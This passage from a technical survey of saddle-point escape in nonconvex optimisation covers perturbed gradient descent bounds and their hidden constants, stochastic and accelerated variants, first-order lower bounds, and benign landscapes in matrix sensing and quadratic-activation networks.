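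**Improve or localise.** The remaining case is a point $\tilde x$ with a small gradient and an eigenvalue of at most $-\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$. Gradient descent cannot travel far without lowering the loss. A step of length $\|x_{i+1}-x_i\|$ lowers the loss by at least $\|x_{i+1}-x_i\|^2/(2\eta)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the total path length over $t$ steps is at most $t$ times the sum of the squared step lengths, so

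$$\|x_t-x_0\|\le\sqrt{2\eta t\,\bigl(f(x_0)-f(x_t)\bigr)} .$$

If the loss falls by less than $F$ in $\tau$ steps, the right-hand side is at most $\frac{1}{5\iota}\sqrt{\varepsilon/\rho}$. The iterates then stay within $S$ of $\tilde x$, even with the noise added. In that ball the Hessian differs from the Hessian at $\tilde x$ by at most $\rho S=\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}/(4\iota)$, so the loss there is nearly quadratic.

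**Two runs side by side.** Take two starting points in the noise ball that differ only along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, $-\gamma$, and let the distance between them be $\eta r_0$. Suppose neither run lowers the loss by $F$ within $\tau$ steps, so both stay within $S$ of $\tilde x$. On an exact quadratic, each step would multiply the difference between the runs by $1+\eta\gamma$. The changing Hessian introduces an error, but the constants keep it below half of the main term throughout. Since $\gamma\ge\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$ and $(1+z)^{1/z}\ge2$ for $0<z\le1$, the growth over $\tau$ steps is at least

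$$\left(1+\frac{\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}}{\ell}\right)^{\iota\ell/\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}}\ge2^{\iota}.$$

The runs end at least $2^{\iota-1}\eta r_0$ apart, so at least one ends at least $2^{\iota-2}\eta r_0$ from $\tilde x$. If $r_0$ exceeds $\omega=2^{2-\iota}\ell S$, this distance is greater than $S$, which is a contradiction, so at least one of the two runs must lower the loss by $F$.

**The stuck region is thin.** A starting point is stuck if gradient descent from it fails to lower the loss by $F$ in $\tau$ steps. Any two stuck points on a line parallel to the escape direction are at most $\eta\omega$ apart, though the region may bend and twist. Jin and colleagues compare it to a thin pancake inside the noise ball.

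The chance that random noise lands in the pancake is at most its thickness, times the volume of a $(d-1)$-dimensional ball of the same radius, divided by the volume of the whole noise ball. With the constants above, this is at most

$$\frac{\ell\sqrt d}{\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}}\;\iota^2\,2^{8-\iota}.$$

The factor $\sqrt d$ arises because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any given plane through its centre. With a million weights, this factor makes landing in the region a thousand times more likely. But each increase of $\iota$ by 1 halves the region's thickness, so raising $\iota$ by about 10 offsets this. The number of weights therefore enters the bound only through a logarithm.

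Suppose the run never visits an $\varepsilon$-second-order stationary point. Then the algorithm adds noise only at points with strong negative curvature. The noise can raise the loss, but by less than $F/2$, so each escape still lowers the loss by at least $F/2$ within $\tau$ steps. There can be at most $2\Delta/F$ escapes, which take at most $2\Delta\tau/F$ steps. Every other step has a gradient norm above $\varepsilon$, and there are at most $2\ell\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ of those. A run longer than the sum of these two step bounds must therefore visit an $\varepsilon$-second-order stationary point. Since $\tau$ contains one factor of $\iota$ and $1/F$ contains three, the sum is of order $\iota^4\,\ell\Delta/\varepsilon^2$.

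Jin and colleagues run the method for

$$T=8\max\left\{\frac{\Delta\tau}{F},\frac{\ell\Delta}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

steps and conclude that at least half of the points visited qualify. Their count for this stronger claim has a gap, because it assumes that every injection of noise lowers the loss. Noise added at a point that already qualifies need not do so.

### What the logarithms hide

For $\ell=\rho=\Delta=1$, $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, a million weights and a failure probability of 1%, the proof requires $\iota$ to be large enough that $T$ times the probability of getting stuck is at most 0.01. The smallest such $\iota$ is about 107, and the other quantities follow from it.

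| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Noise radius | $2\times10^{-13}$ |
| Waiting time after each injection of noise | 10,700 steps |
| Guaranteed drop in loss per escape | $8\times10^{-15}$ |
| Total steps $T$ | $5\times10^{18}$ |

At a thousand steps per second, this run would last more than 160 million years. Plain gradient descent is guaranteed to find a small gradient within $2\ell\Delta/\varepsilon^2 = 2\times10^8$ steps, which would take a little over two days. The hidden factor is about 26 billion. The noise would also have no effect in 32-bit arithmetic, because it moves each weight by only about $2\times10^{-16}$, which is lost to rounding for any weight of ordinary size.

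Most of this factor comes from $\iota^4$, which is large even in one dimension, and from round constants such as 400 and 50, which keep the proof short. Very little comes from the number of weights. With a single weight, $\iota$ would be about 96 instead of 107, and the bound would be about a third lower. Going from a million weights to a trillion raises the bound by less than half.

These are worst-case constants, and a rough calculation gives a far smaller number of steps. Suppose the weights sit exactly on a saddle with curvature $-0.01$ and the noise has radius $10^{-4}$. The component along the escape direction starts at about $10^{-7}$ and grows by 1% per step, so it reaches 0.01 after about 1,160 steps. If the curvature stays roughly steady, the loss falls by about $5\times10^{-7}$. Even if the whole drop in loss came from two million such escapes, the run would take about $2\times10^9$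 steps, roughly ten times the bound for plain gradient descent. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the number of steps grows with accuracy and dimension, but useless for predicting training time.

### Random batches of examples

The 2019 paper also covers stochastic gradient descent, assuming that the error of each batch's gradient estimate averages to zero and has a typical size of at most $\sigma$. Perturbed stochastic gradient descent then finds an $\varepsilon$-second-order stationary point within

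$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\ell\Delta}{\varepsilon^2}\,N\right)\text{ steps},\qquad N=1+\min\left\{\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\tilde\ell^2}{\ell\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}},\;\frac{\sigma^2d}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

Here $\tilde\ell$ is a Lipschitz constant for the stochastic gradients, which are computed from single examples or batches. If $\tilde\ell$ is finite, the number of steps grows as $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for small $\varepsilon$, the same rate at which ordinary stochastic gradient descent finds a point with a small gradient. If the stochastic gradients are discontinuous, $\tilde\ell$ is infinite and the bound becomes $d\,\varepsilon^{-4}$.

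In this version of the proof, the factor $d$ comes from comparing two runs that use the same batches and the same added noise, except that the noise along the escape direction has opposite signs. If the stochastic gradients are Lipschitz, a batch pushes two nearby runs in almost the same way, and most of its error cancels in their difference. Without that property, the batch error can be much larger than the difference, so the added noise must be at least as strong as the batch error along the escape direction. Noise of length $r$ has a component of only about $r/\sqrt d$ in any one direction, so $r$ must be about $\sigma\sqrt d$. To remain stable under that much noise, the algorithm needs steps smaller by a factor of about $d$.

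ReLU networks have kinks, which make their stochastic gradients discontinuous. With finitely many examples, the full training loss has kinks too, so neither version of the theorem covers it.

A batch of $m$ examples divides the number of steps by $m$ without raising the total number of gradient computations, as long as $m$ is no larger than about $N$. An earlier analysis by Daneshmand and colleagues relies on batch error instead of added noise, and needs about $\gamma^{-4}\varepsilon^{-5}$ steps when the variance of that error along every escape direction is at least $\gamma$. According to the 2019 paper, $\gamma$ generally scales as $1/d$, which brings back a factor of $d^4$.

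Methods that evaluate each example's gradient at two nearby weight settings improve the rate to $\varepsilon^{-3}$, because the difference between the two gradients is much less noisy than either one. *Matching Complexity for Second-Order Stationary Point with Sample Reuse* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) establishes the optimal complexity for algorithms that can store examples, reuse them and compute full Hessians. If the curvature tolerance is a separate number $\gamma$, this complexity is of order $\varepsilon^{-3}+\gamma^{-3}$ up to logarithmic factors, in the worst case over high-dimensional problems. The optimal complexity rises to $\varepsilon^{-3}+\gamma^{-5}$ if every query uses a fresh example. The two rates agree at the usual tolerance $\gamma\approx\sqrt\varepsilon$, where the gradient term dominates, and storing examples helps only when the curvature requirement is stricter.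 A full Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries for a network with a million weights, so the result is mainly a limit on what any method could achieve.

### Faster methods

When the Hessian is Lipschitz, accelerated gradient descent can be faster than gradient descent because it carries momentum from one step to the next. For example, it solves a badly conditioned convex quadratic in far fewer steps. With noise added when the gradient is small, its bound on the number of steps is of order $\varepsilon^{-7/4}$ up to logarithms, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for perturbed gradient descent. At $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, the power of $\varepsilon$ falls from $10^8$ to $10^7$.

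The logarithmic factors can cancel this gain. Zhang and Li (2021), in *Escape saddle points by a simple gradient-descent based algorithm*, list the powers of $\log d$ in earlier bounds and propose a method with a much smaller power. Almost all of the uniform noise points in useless directions, so the useful part takes about $\log d$ steps to grow, and the guaranteed drop in the loss is then only of order $1/\log^3d$.

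Zhang and Li instead use those steps only to find the escape direction. Near a saddle $\tilde x$, the difference $\nabla f(\tilde x+y)-\nabla f(\tilde x)$ is almost exactly the Hessian times $y$. Their algorithm starts from a random $y$ and repeatedly subtracts $1/\ell$ times this difference, rescaling $y$ to keep the gradient queries close to the saddle. This is the power method, a standard way to find the leading eigenvector of a matrix, applied to $I-\nabla^2f(\tilde x)/\ell$, so the component of $y$ along the direction of most negative curvature grows fastest. With high probability, this finds a direction with curvature of at most $-\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}/4$, and one larger step along it lowers the loss by an amount that does not shrink as $d$ grows. In their experiments, the method typically escaped in less than a third as many steps as perturbed gradient descent and succeeded more often.

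The table evaluates the bounds at $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ and a million weights, using natural logarithms and leaving out constants and all other logarithmic factors.

| Method | Bound | Power of $\varepsilon$ | Power of $\log d$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed gradient descent | $\log^4d\;\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $10^{8}$ | $4\times10^{4}$ | $4\times10^{12}$ |
| Perturbed accelerated gradient descent | $\log^6d\;\varepsilon^{-7/4}$ | $10^{7}$ | $7\times10^{6}$ | $7\times10^{13}$ |
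| Accelerated descent with curvature search | $\log d\;\varepsilon^{-7/4}$ | $10^{7}$ | 14 | $1.4\times10^{8}$ |
| Perturbed stochastic gradient descent | $\log^{15}d\;\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $10^{16}$ | $10^{17}$ | $10^{33}$ |
| Stochastic descent with curvature search | $\log^2d\;\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $10^{16}$ | 190 | $2\times10^{18}$ |

For any network of realistic size, $\log^{15}d$ is larger than $d$, so a bound that is polylogarithmic in the dimension can be worse than a linear one. These are all upper bounds, though, and a large exponent may be due more to the proof than to the method.

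Methods that compute the full Hessian need only about $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ steps, but each step is far more expensive.

### The limit for methods that use only gradients

If the loss has a Lipschitz gradient and no further smoothness, no method can beat $\varepsilon^{-2}$ in the worst case, even for finding a small gradient. With a Lipschitz Hessian as well, the best upper bound was $\varepsilon^{-7/4}$ and the best lower bound was $\varepsilon^{-12/7}$, a difference of 1/28 in the exponent. Zhou (2026), in *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, closed this gap. For every deterministic method that sees only function values and gradients, there is a loss on which it needs at least of the order of

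$$\Delta\,\ell^{1/2}\rho^{1/4}\,\varepsilon^{-7/4}$$

queries to find a gradient norm of at most $\varepsilon$. A second-order stationary point also has a small gradient, so it is at least as hard to find.

Earlier lower bounds used a chain of variables in which each gradient query reveals one new variable, and the gradient stays large until the queries reach the end. Zhou replaced each variable with a block of variables joined by a badly conditioned quadratic. A signal enters at the front of a block and moves through it one variable per query, and the non-convex part of the loss depends only on the back half. Up to constants, there are $\Delta\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}/\varepsilon^2$ blocks and each takes $\sqrt{\ell/\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}}$ queries to cross, so the lower bound is the product of the two. With $\ell=\rho=\Delta=1$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, and ignoring constants, there are a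 million blocks of ten queries each.

Zhou had thought about the problem since 2019 without much progress. In May 2026 he gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro the relevant literature and asked it to search for a construction, and after several rounds it proposed the block chain. Zhou then checked and simplified the proofs. The paper's explicit constants are as extreme as those in the upper bound. With $\ell=\rho=\Delta=1$, the theorem applies only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $8\times10^{-16}$.

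Perturbed gradient descent uses randomness, so a lower bound for deterministic methods does not cover it. The deterministic proof rotates the hard loss according to the queries the method will make, and a randomised method's queries cannot be predicted in this way. Two papers from October 2026 avoid this problem by fixing a random family of hard losses in advance. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Lower Bounds for Randomized First-Order Methods in Hessian-Lipschitz Nonconvex Optimization*, prove the same bound, with the same dependence on $\Delta$, $\ell$ and $\rho$, for every randomised method that succeeds with probability at least 2/3. An automated research system built on GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all of the work on this paper and on the one by Chen, Wu and colleagues. Zhou, Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026), in *Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness*, independently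 reach the same exponent. Noise lets gradient descent leave saddles, but in high dimensions it does not speed up the worst-case search for small gradients.

These bounds require very many variables. The construction by Zhou, Sugiyama and Suzuki uses at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-5}$ variables, or $10^{20}$ for $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$. Faster methods exist when there are few variables. In two dimensions, a randomised algorithm by Zhou and colleagues needs only about $\varepsilon^{-6/5}$ gradient queries. Other methods need about $d^{1/3}\varepsilon^{-3/2}+d$ queries in $d$ dimensions, but for a million weights and $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ this is $10^8$, more than the $10^7$ that accelerated methods need.

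Restricting the weights to a bounded region makes it easier to find a point that satisfies the first-order conditions, but not one that also satisfies the curvature condition. Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos (2026) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* that finding a point that satisfies both is as hard as it is without constraints, even on the unit square, when the required accuracy can be exponentially fine. Under a stricter definition of curvature at the boundary, even checking whether a given point satisfies both is intractable in high dimensions unless P = NP.

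## Benign landscapes: when every local minimum is global

Second-order stationary points include spurious local minima, so perturbed gradient descent is sure to succeed only if the loss has none. A loss has a benign landscape if it meets two conditions:

- Every local minimum is a global minimum.
- Every other critical point is strict.

Together, the conditions make every second-order stationary point a global minimum, as Jin and colleagues note. Such a point has zero gradient and no negative curvature, so it must be a local minimum by the second condition and therefore global by the first. The converse also holds for twice-differentiable losses, because local minima and non-strict saddles are all second-order stationary. Proofs therefore usually show only that every second-order stationary point is a global minimum.

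Neither the absence of spurious local minima nor the strict-saddle condition is enough alone. The function $(x^2-1)^2+x/2$ satisfies the strict-saddle condition but has a spurious minimum near $x=0.93$. Linear networks with three or more layers have no spurious minima, but their saddle at the origin is not strict.

If the landscape is benign and plain gradient descent converges from a random start, the limit is a global minimum with probability one. Perturbed gradient descent needs a stronger condition on the landscape, because it only finds approximate second-order stationary points, whose values can be far above the minimum. For example, $x^2/(1+x^2)$ has a benign landscape, with its only critical point at the global minimum, $x=0$. But at $x=100$ its slope is about $2\times10^{-6}$ and its curvature about $-6\times10^{-8}$, while its value is 0.9999, close to its upper bound of 1.

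Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*, relax the 2015 condition described above by dropping the requirement of positive curvature around each minimum, which allows flat valleys of minima. The relaxed condition requires every point to have a gradient norm of at least $\theta$, have negative curvature of at least $\gamma$ in some direction, or lie within $\zeta$ of a local minimum. If $\varepsilon<\theta$ and $\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}<\gamma$, every $\varepsilon$-second-order stationary point lies within $\zeta$ of a local minimum.

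### Finding the leading eigenvector

Let $M$ be a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_1>\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d\ge0$ and unit eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_d$. A symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues is positive semidefinite. The best approximation to $M$ of the form $xx^\top$ minimises

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\|xx^\top-M\|^2,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The derivatives are

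$$\nabla f(x)=2(xx^\top-M)x,\qquad \nabla^2f(x)=2\bigl(\|x\|^2I+2xx^\top-M\bigr).$$

The gradient is zero exactly when $Mx=\|x\|^2x$. So $x$ is either zero or an eigenvector whose squared length equals its eigenvalue, and the critical points are $0$ and $\pm\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,v_k$. (If an eigenvalue repeats, every vector of the right length in its eigenspace is critical.)

The curvature along $v_1$ is $2(\lambda_k-\lambda_1)$ at $\pm\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,v_k$ with $k\ge2$, and $-2\lambda_1$ at the origin, both negative. At $\pm\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,v_1$, the curvature is $4\lambda_1$ along $v_1$ and $2(\lambda_1-\lambda_i)$ along every other $v_i$, all positive, so these two points are the only local minima. They are global because the loss at $\pm\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,v_k$ is half the sum of the squares of the other eigenvalues, which is smallest for $k=1$.

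Chi, Lu and Chen (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, plot the case where $M$ has 1 on the diagonal and $-0.5$ elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. With the factor $\frac12$ used here, the critical points are as follows.

| Critical point | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 1.25 | $-3$, $-1$ | Local maximum |
| $\pm(0.5,\,0.5)$ | 1.125 | $-2$, $2$ | Strict saddle |
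| $\pm(0.866,\,-0.866)$ | 0.125 | $2$, $6$ | Global minimum |

The gap $\lambda_1-\lambda_2$ controls the speed of gradient descent. When the gap is small, the negative curvature at $\pm\sqrt{\lambda_2}\,v_2$ is weak, so gradient descent leaves these points slowly, although their excess loss, $\frac12(\lambda_1^2-\lambda_2^2)$, is small too. Chi and colleagues also prove that if gradient descent starts within $(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)/(15\sqrt{\lambda_1})$ of the minimum, with a step size of $1/(9\lambda_1)$ for this $f$, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most $1-(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)/(18\lambda_1)$. For the matrix in the table this factor is $26/27$, so each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes at most about 61 steps.

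### Matrix problems with incomplete data

In the eigenvector problem the whole matrix is known. In matrix sensing, the task is to recover an unknown positive semidefinite matrix $M^\star=U^\star U^{\star\top}$ of rank $r$ from $n$ numbers $b_i=\langle A_i,M^\star\rangle$. Here $\langle A,B\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the matrices $A_i$ are known. The loss over $d\times r$ matrices $U$ is

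$$f(U)=\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(\langle A_i,UU^\top\rangle-b_i\bigr)^2 .$$

The measurements have the restricted isometry property if, for every matrix $P$ of rank at most $2r$, the average of $\langle A_i,P\rangle^2$ lies between $(1-\delta)\|P\|^2$ and $(1+\delta)\|P\|^2$. Matrices $A_i$ with independent Gaussian entries have this property with high probability once $n$ is a large enough multiple of $rd$.

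Ge and colleagues prove that the landscape is benign by looking in a single direction, towards the nearest global minimum. Rotating the columns of $U^\star$ by an orthogonal matrix $R$ leaves $U^\star U^{\star\top}$ unchanged, so let $\Delta=U-U^\star R$ with the $R$ that makes $\Delta$ shortest. Write $E=UU^\top-M^\star$ for the error, $D=\Delta\Delta^\top$, and $[P,Q]$ for the average of $\langle A_i,P\rangle\langle A_i,Q\rangle$. Expanding $M^\star=(U-\Delta)(U-\Delta)^\top$ gives $U\Delta^\top+\Delta U^\top=E+D$. The slope of $f$ along $\Delta$ is therefore $[E,E+D]$, which is zero at a critical point, so $[E,D]=-[E,E]$. The second derivative along $\Delta$ is then

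$$[E+D,E+D]+2[E,D]=[D,D]-3[E,E].$$

A general inequality gives $\|D\|^2\le2\|E\|^2$. With restricted isometry, the second derivative is at most $2(1+\delta)\|E\|^2-3(1-\delta)\|E\|^2=-(1-5\delta)\|E\|^2$. This bound is negative when $\delta<1/5$, so every critical point with the wrong matrix has a direction of negative curvature. Ge and colleagues take $\delta=1/10$ and obtain explicit margins.

In matrix completion, which recommendation systems use, each measurement is one entry of $M^\star$. Restricted isometry fails because a matrix whose few nonzero entries are all unseen would give only zero measurements. The proofs instead assume that $M^\star$ is incoherent, meaning that it is not concentrated in a few rows, and add a penalty for large rows of $U$. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers proved that several problems of this kind have benign landscapes.

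| Problem | Data | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix sensing | Linear measurements of a rank-$r$ matrix | Restricted isometry |
| Matrix completion | A random subset of entries | Incoherence; each entry seen with probability at least of order $\mu^3r^4\kappa^4\log d/d$ |
| Robust principal component analysis | All entries, some badly corrupted | Incoherence; corrupted share of each row and column at most of order $1/(\mu r\kappa^5)$ |
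| Phase retrieval | Squared inner products with an unknown vector | Enough Gaussian measurement vectors |
| Tensor decomposition | A multi-dimensional array that is a sum of simple terms | Orthogonal components |

Here $\mu\ge1$ measures how concentrated the matrix is, and $\kappa$ is the ratio of its largest to its smallest non-zero eigenvalue. The rates for completion and corruption are for symmetric matrices. The loss in robust principal component analysis is not twice differentiable, so the proof replaces strictness with the condition that some smooth function touches the loss at the point, lies above it elsewhere, and curves downward at that point.

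The assumptions are demanding. For matrix completion with $r=5$, $\kappa=2$, and $\mu$ and the hidden constant set to 1, the required probability of observing each entry falls below 1 only when $d$ exceeds about 117,000. For smaller matrices, the theorem does not cover any case with missing entries.

### Two-layer networks with quadratic activation

Replacing the ReLU with $\sigma(z)=z^2$ turns a two-layer network into a matrix problem. Practitioners rarely use this activation, but *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function* (2019) motivates it as a second-order approximation of general activations. With $m$ hidden neurons, input weights in the rows of an $m\times d$ matrix $W$, and all output weights fixed at 1, the output is

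$$\sum_{r=1}^m(w_r^\top x)^2=x^\top W^\top Wx=\langle xx^\top,Z\rangle,\qquad Z=W^\top W.$$

Training is thus matrix sensing with measurement matrices $x_ix_i^\top$. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (2017) uses this connection, but the sensing theorem does not carry over. For Gaussian inputs, the average of $\langle xx^\top,P\rangle^2$ is $2\|P\|^2+(\operatorname{tr}P)^2$, where the trace $\operatorname{tr}P$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Two rank-2 matrices of equal norm can differ in this average by a factor of 2, so restricted isometry fails. The proof for networks relies on width instead and works for any data.

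**The loss is convex in $Z$.** The squared training loss is $L(W)=g(W^\top W)$, where

$$g(Z)=\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(x_i^\top Zx_i-y_i\bigr)^2$$

is a convex quadratic function of $Z$. Let $G=\nabla g(Z)=\frac1n\sum_i(x_i^\top Zx_i-y_i)\,x_ix_i^\top$. Moving from $W$ to $W+tU$ changes $Z$ by $t(W^\top U+U^\top W)+t^2U^\top U$. Collecting powers of $t$ shows that the gradient of $L$ is $2WG$, and that the second derivative along $U$ is

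$$2\langle G,U^\top U\rangle+\frac4n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(x_i^\top W^\top Ux_i\bigr)^2 .$$

At a second-order stationary point, $WG=0$ and this expression is non-negative for every $U$. The obstacle is that the sum of squares can offset a negative first term.

Suppose $W$ has rank less than $m$. Then some unit vector $a\in\mathbb{R}^m$ satisfies $a^\top W=0$. For any $b\in\mathbb{R}^d$, take $U=ab^\top$. Then $W^\top U=0$, so the sum of squares in the second-order condition vanishes. Since $U^\top U=bb^\top$, the condition becomes $b^\top Gb\ge0$ for every $b$, so $G$ is positive semidefinite.

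In the simplest case, one neuron's input weights are all zero. Changing them to small weights $tb$ adds $t^2(b^\top x)^2$ to the output and changes the loss by about $t^2\,b^\top Gb$. If this were negative for some $b$, a small step in that direction would lower the loss. If no neuron has all-zero weights but the rows of $W$ are linearly dependent, an orthogonal transformation of the rows makes one of them zero without changing $Z$.

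**This is the optimality condition of the convex problem.** Let $Z'$ be any other positive semidefinite matrix. By convexity,

$$g(Z')\ge g(Z)+\langle G,Z'\rangle-\langle G,Z\rangle .$$

The last term is zero because $\langle G,W^\top W\rangle=\langle WG,W\rangle$ and $WG=0$. The middle term is non-negative because $G$ and $Z'$ are both positive semidefinite. So $g(Z')\ge g(Z)$, and no quadratic network of this form has a lower loss, whatever its width.

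If $m>d$, the rank of $W$ is always less than $m$, so a spare direction always exists. The remaining case is $m=d$ with $W$ of full rank. Then $W$ is invertible, so $WG=0$ implies $G=0$, and the same inequality holds. The landscape is therefore benign whenever $m\ge d$.

*On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation* (Du and Lee, 2018) proves this for every loss that is convex and twice continuously differentiable in the network's output, with or without weight decay. The proof covers weight decay because the squared norm of $W$ is the trace of $Z$, which is linear in $Z$.

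### Negative labels and narrower networks

A network whose output weights are all 1 never outputs a negative number, so even its global minimum can have a large training loss. Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017), in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, instead fix at least $d$ positive and at least $d$ negative output weights, so the network has at least $2d$ neurons. They prove that the landscape is then benign for squared loss on any data. If the weights of either group have rank $d$, then $G=0$ as before. Otherwise each group has a spare direction. The spare direction in the positive group makes $G$ positive semidefinite and the one in the negative group makes $-G$ positive semidefinite, so $G=0$ again.

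For almost all inputs, the matrices $x_ix_i^\top$ are linearly independent when $n\le d(d+1)/2$. Then $G=0$ only if every error is zero, so the network fits any labels exactly, including random ones.

For $m<d$, the spare-direction argument still works wherever $W$ has rank below $m$, but it does not cover second-order stationary points of rank $m$. Du and Lee exclude such points when $m(m+1)/2>n$, or roughly $m\ge\sqrt{2n}$, but only after adding a term $\langle C,W^\top W\rangle$ to the loss, where $C$ is a small random positive semidefinite matrix.

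Their proof counts dimensions. Without weight decay, a critical point of rank $m$ requires $W(G+C)=0$, so the null space of $G+C$ must have dimension at least $m$. The set of symmetric $d\times d$ matrices with this property has $m(m+1)/2$ fewer dimensions than the space of all symmetric matrices. Since $G$ is a combination of the $n$ matrices $x_ix_i^\top$, subtracting it to obtain $C$ adds at most $n$ dimensions to this set. If $n<m(m+1)/2$, the matrices $C$ that allow such a point therefore have zero volume, and a random $C$ avoids them with probability one.

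If $\|C\|\le\delta$, the original loss at a global minimum of the altered loss exceeds its lowest possible value by at most $\delta\|W^\star\|^2$, where $W^\star$ is a global minimum of the original loss. The paper's abstract omits the random term, but the theorem does not rule out spurious minima of the original loss.

The table applies the three conditions to a data set as large as CIFAR-10, with 50,000 examples and 3,072 numbers per image.

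| Result | Width condition | Neurons needed | Output weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and Lee | $m\ge d$ | 3,072 | All 1 | Original |
| Soltanolkotabi and colleagues | $m\ge2d$ | 6,144 | At least $d$ of each sign | Original |
| Du and Lee | $m(m+1)/2>n$ | 316 | All 1 | With random term |

Even a network with 316 neurons has about 970,000 weights, 19 times the number of examples. Experiments by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues suggest that far fewer weights are enough. They trained quadratic networks on 100 Gaussian examples with 20 inputs, labelled by a random teacher network, and counted a setting as a success only if gradient descent reached a global minimum from every random start. Success became more likely than not at about 5.5 neurons, or 110 weights for 100 examples. The theorems require 20 neurons, or 14 with the random term. However, a few random starts can miss a spurious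 minimum, so the experiment does not show that the landscape is benign at that width.

### Guarantees for gradient descent, and the smoothness gap

For quadratic networks, a benign landscape does not by itself give a convergence theorem, because the bounds for perturbed gradient descent assume global Lipschitz constants. The loss is a polynomial of degree four in the weights, so it has such constants only on bounded regions. With one neuron and one example, $x=y=1$, the loss is $\frac12(w^2-1)^2$. A step size of 0.1 is safe near a minimum, but from $w=10$ it moves the weight to $-188$, and the next steps diverge.

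In *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) replace the global constants with the weaker assumption that some increasing function of the loss bounds the sizes of the second and third derivatives. They choose the step size from the starting loss so that each plain step and each successful noisy escape attempt lowers the loss, which keeps the weights in the region where the bounds hold. Perturbed gradient descent then finds a point with gradient norm at most $\varepsilon$ and no curvature below $-\sqrt\varepsilon$ in about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps, up to logarithms and a constant that depends on the starting loss.

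Quadratic networks with output weights of 1 satisfy this assumption. The error on each example is at most $\sqrt{2nL}$, so $\|Wx_i\|^2\le|y_i|+\sqrt{2nL}$, and the second and third derivatives depend on $W$ only through the vectors $Wx_i$.

The same bound completes the argument for plain gradient descent. Suppose the random start lies in a bounded region and the step size is small enough for that region. The loss then falls at every step, and the weights stay bounded because gradient steps never change $W$ in directions orthogonal to all the inputs. Since the loss is a polynomial, bounded iterates converge to a critical point. By Musat and Boumal's theorem, that point is a strict saddle with probability zero for almost every such step size. Plain gradient descent therefore converges to a global minimum with probability one if $m\ge d$, though this argument does not bound the number of steps.

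Perturbed gradient descent has such a bound if $m>d$, because the convexity argument tolerates small errors. If the gradient norm is at most $\varepsilon$ and no curvature is below $-\sqrt\varepsilon$, the spare direction gives $b^\top Gb\ge-\frac12\sqrt\varepsilon\,\|b\|^2$, and the convexity inequality becomes

$$L(W)-L(W^\star)\le\tfrac12\,\varepsilon\,\|W\|+\tfrac12\sqrt\varepsilon\,\|W^\star\|^2 .$$

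The first term depends only on the part of $W$ along the inputs, which the starting loss bounds. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues published a bound of the same form for Gaussian inputs and labels from a teacher network, with $n$ between order $d\log d$ and order $d^2$.

The second term makes the guarantee slow. To reduce the excess loss to 0.01 when $\|W^\star\|^2=100$, $\varepsilon$ must be about $4\times10^{-8}$, so the $\varepsilon^{-2}$ bound is about $6\times10^{14}$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each further tenfold reduction in the excess loss multiplies the number of steps by 10,000.

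Two of the published results lack even this guarantee. With output weights of both signs, large positive and negative contributions can cancel. The loss $\frac12(w_1^2-w_2^2)^2$ is zero whenever $w_1=w_2=w$, but its curvature there reaches $8w^2$, so no function of the loss bounds it. Weight decay would restore the bound but change the minimum. For networks with about $\sqrt{2n}$ neurons, Du and Lee prove that the saddles are strict but give no lower limit on their negative curvature, so the number of steps could be arbitrarily large.

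All these proofs require the output to be linear in $W^\top W$, which holds only for quadratic activations. ReLU networks lack this property, and their landscapes can contain spurious local minima, as *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) describes.

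## Degenerate saddles: no bad minima, but slow or intractable training

A loss with no spurious local minima can still be very slow to minimise if it has degenerate saddles. These are saddles that are not strict, so descent directions appear only in third or higher derivatives. A small displacement from a strict saddle grows exponentially, but one from a degenerate saddle grows much more slowly. The guarantees for perturbed gradient descent do not cover degenerate saddles.

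### Deep linear networks

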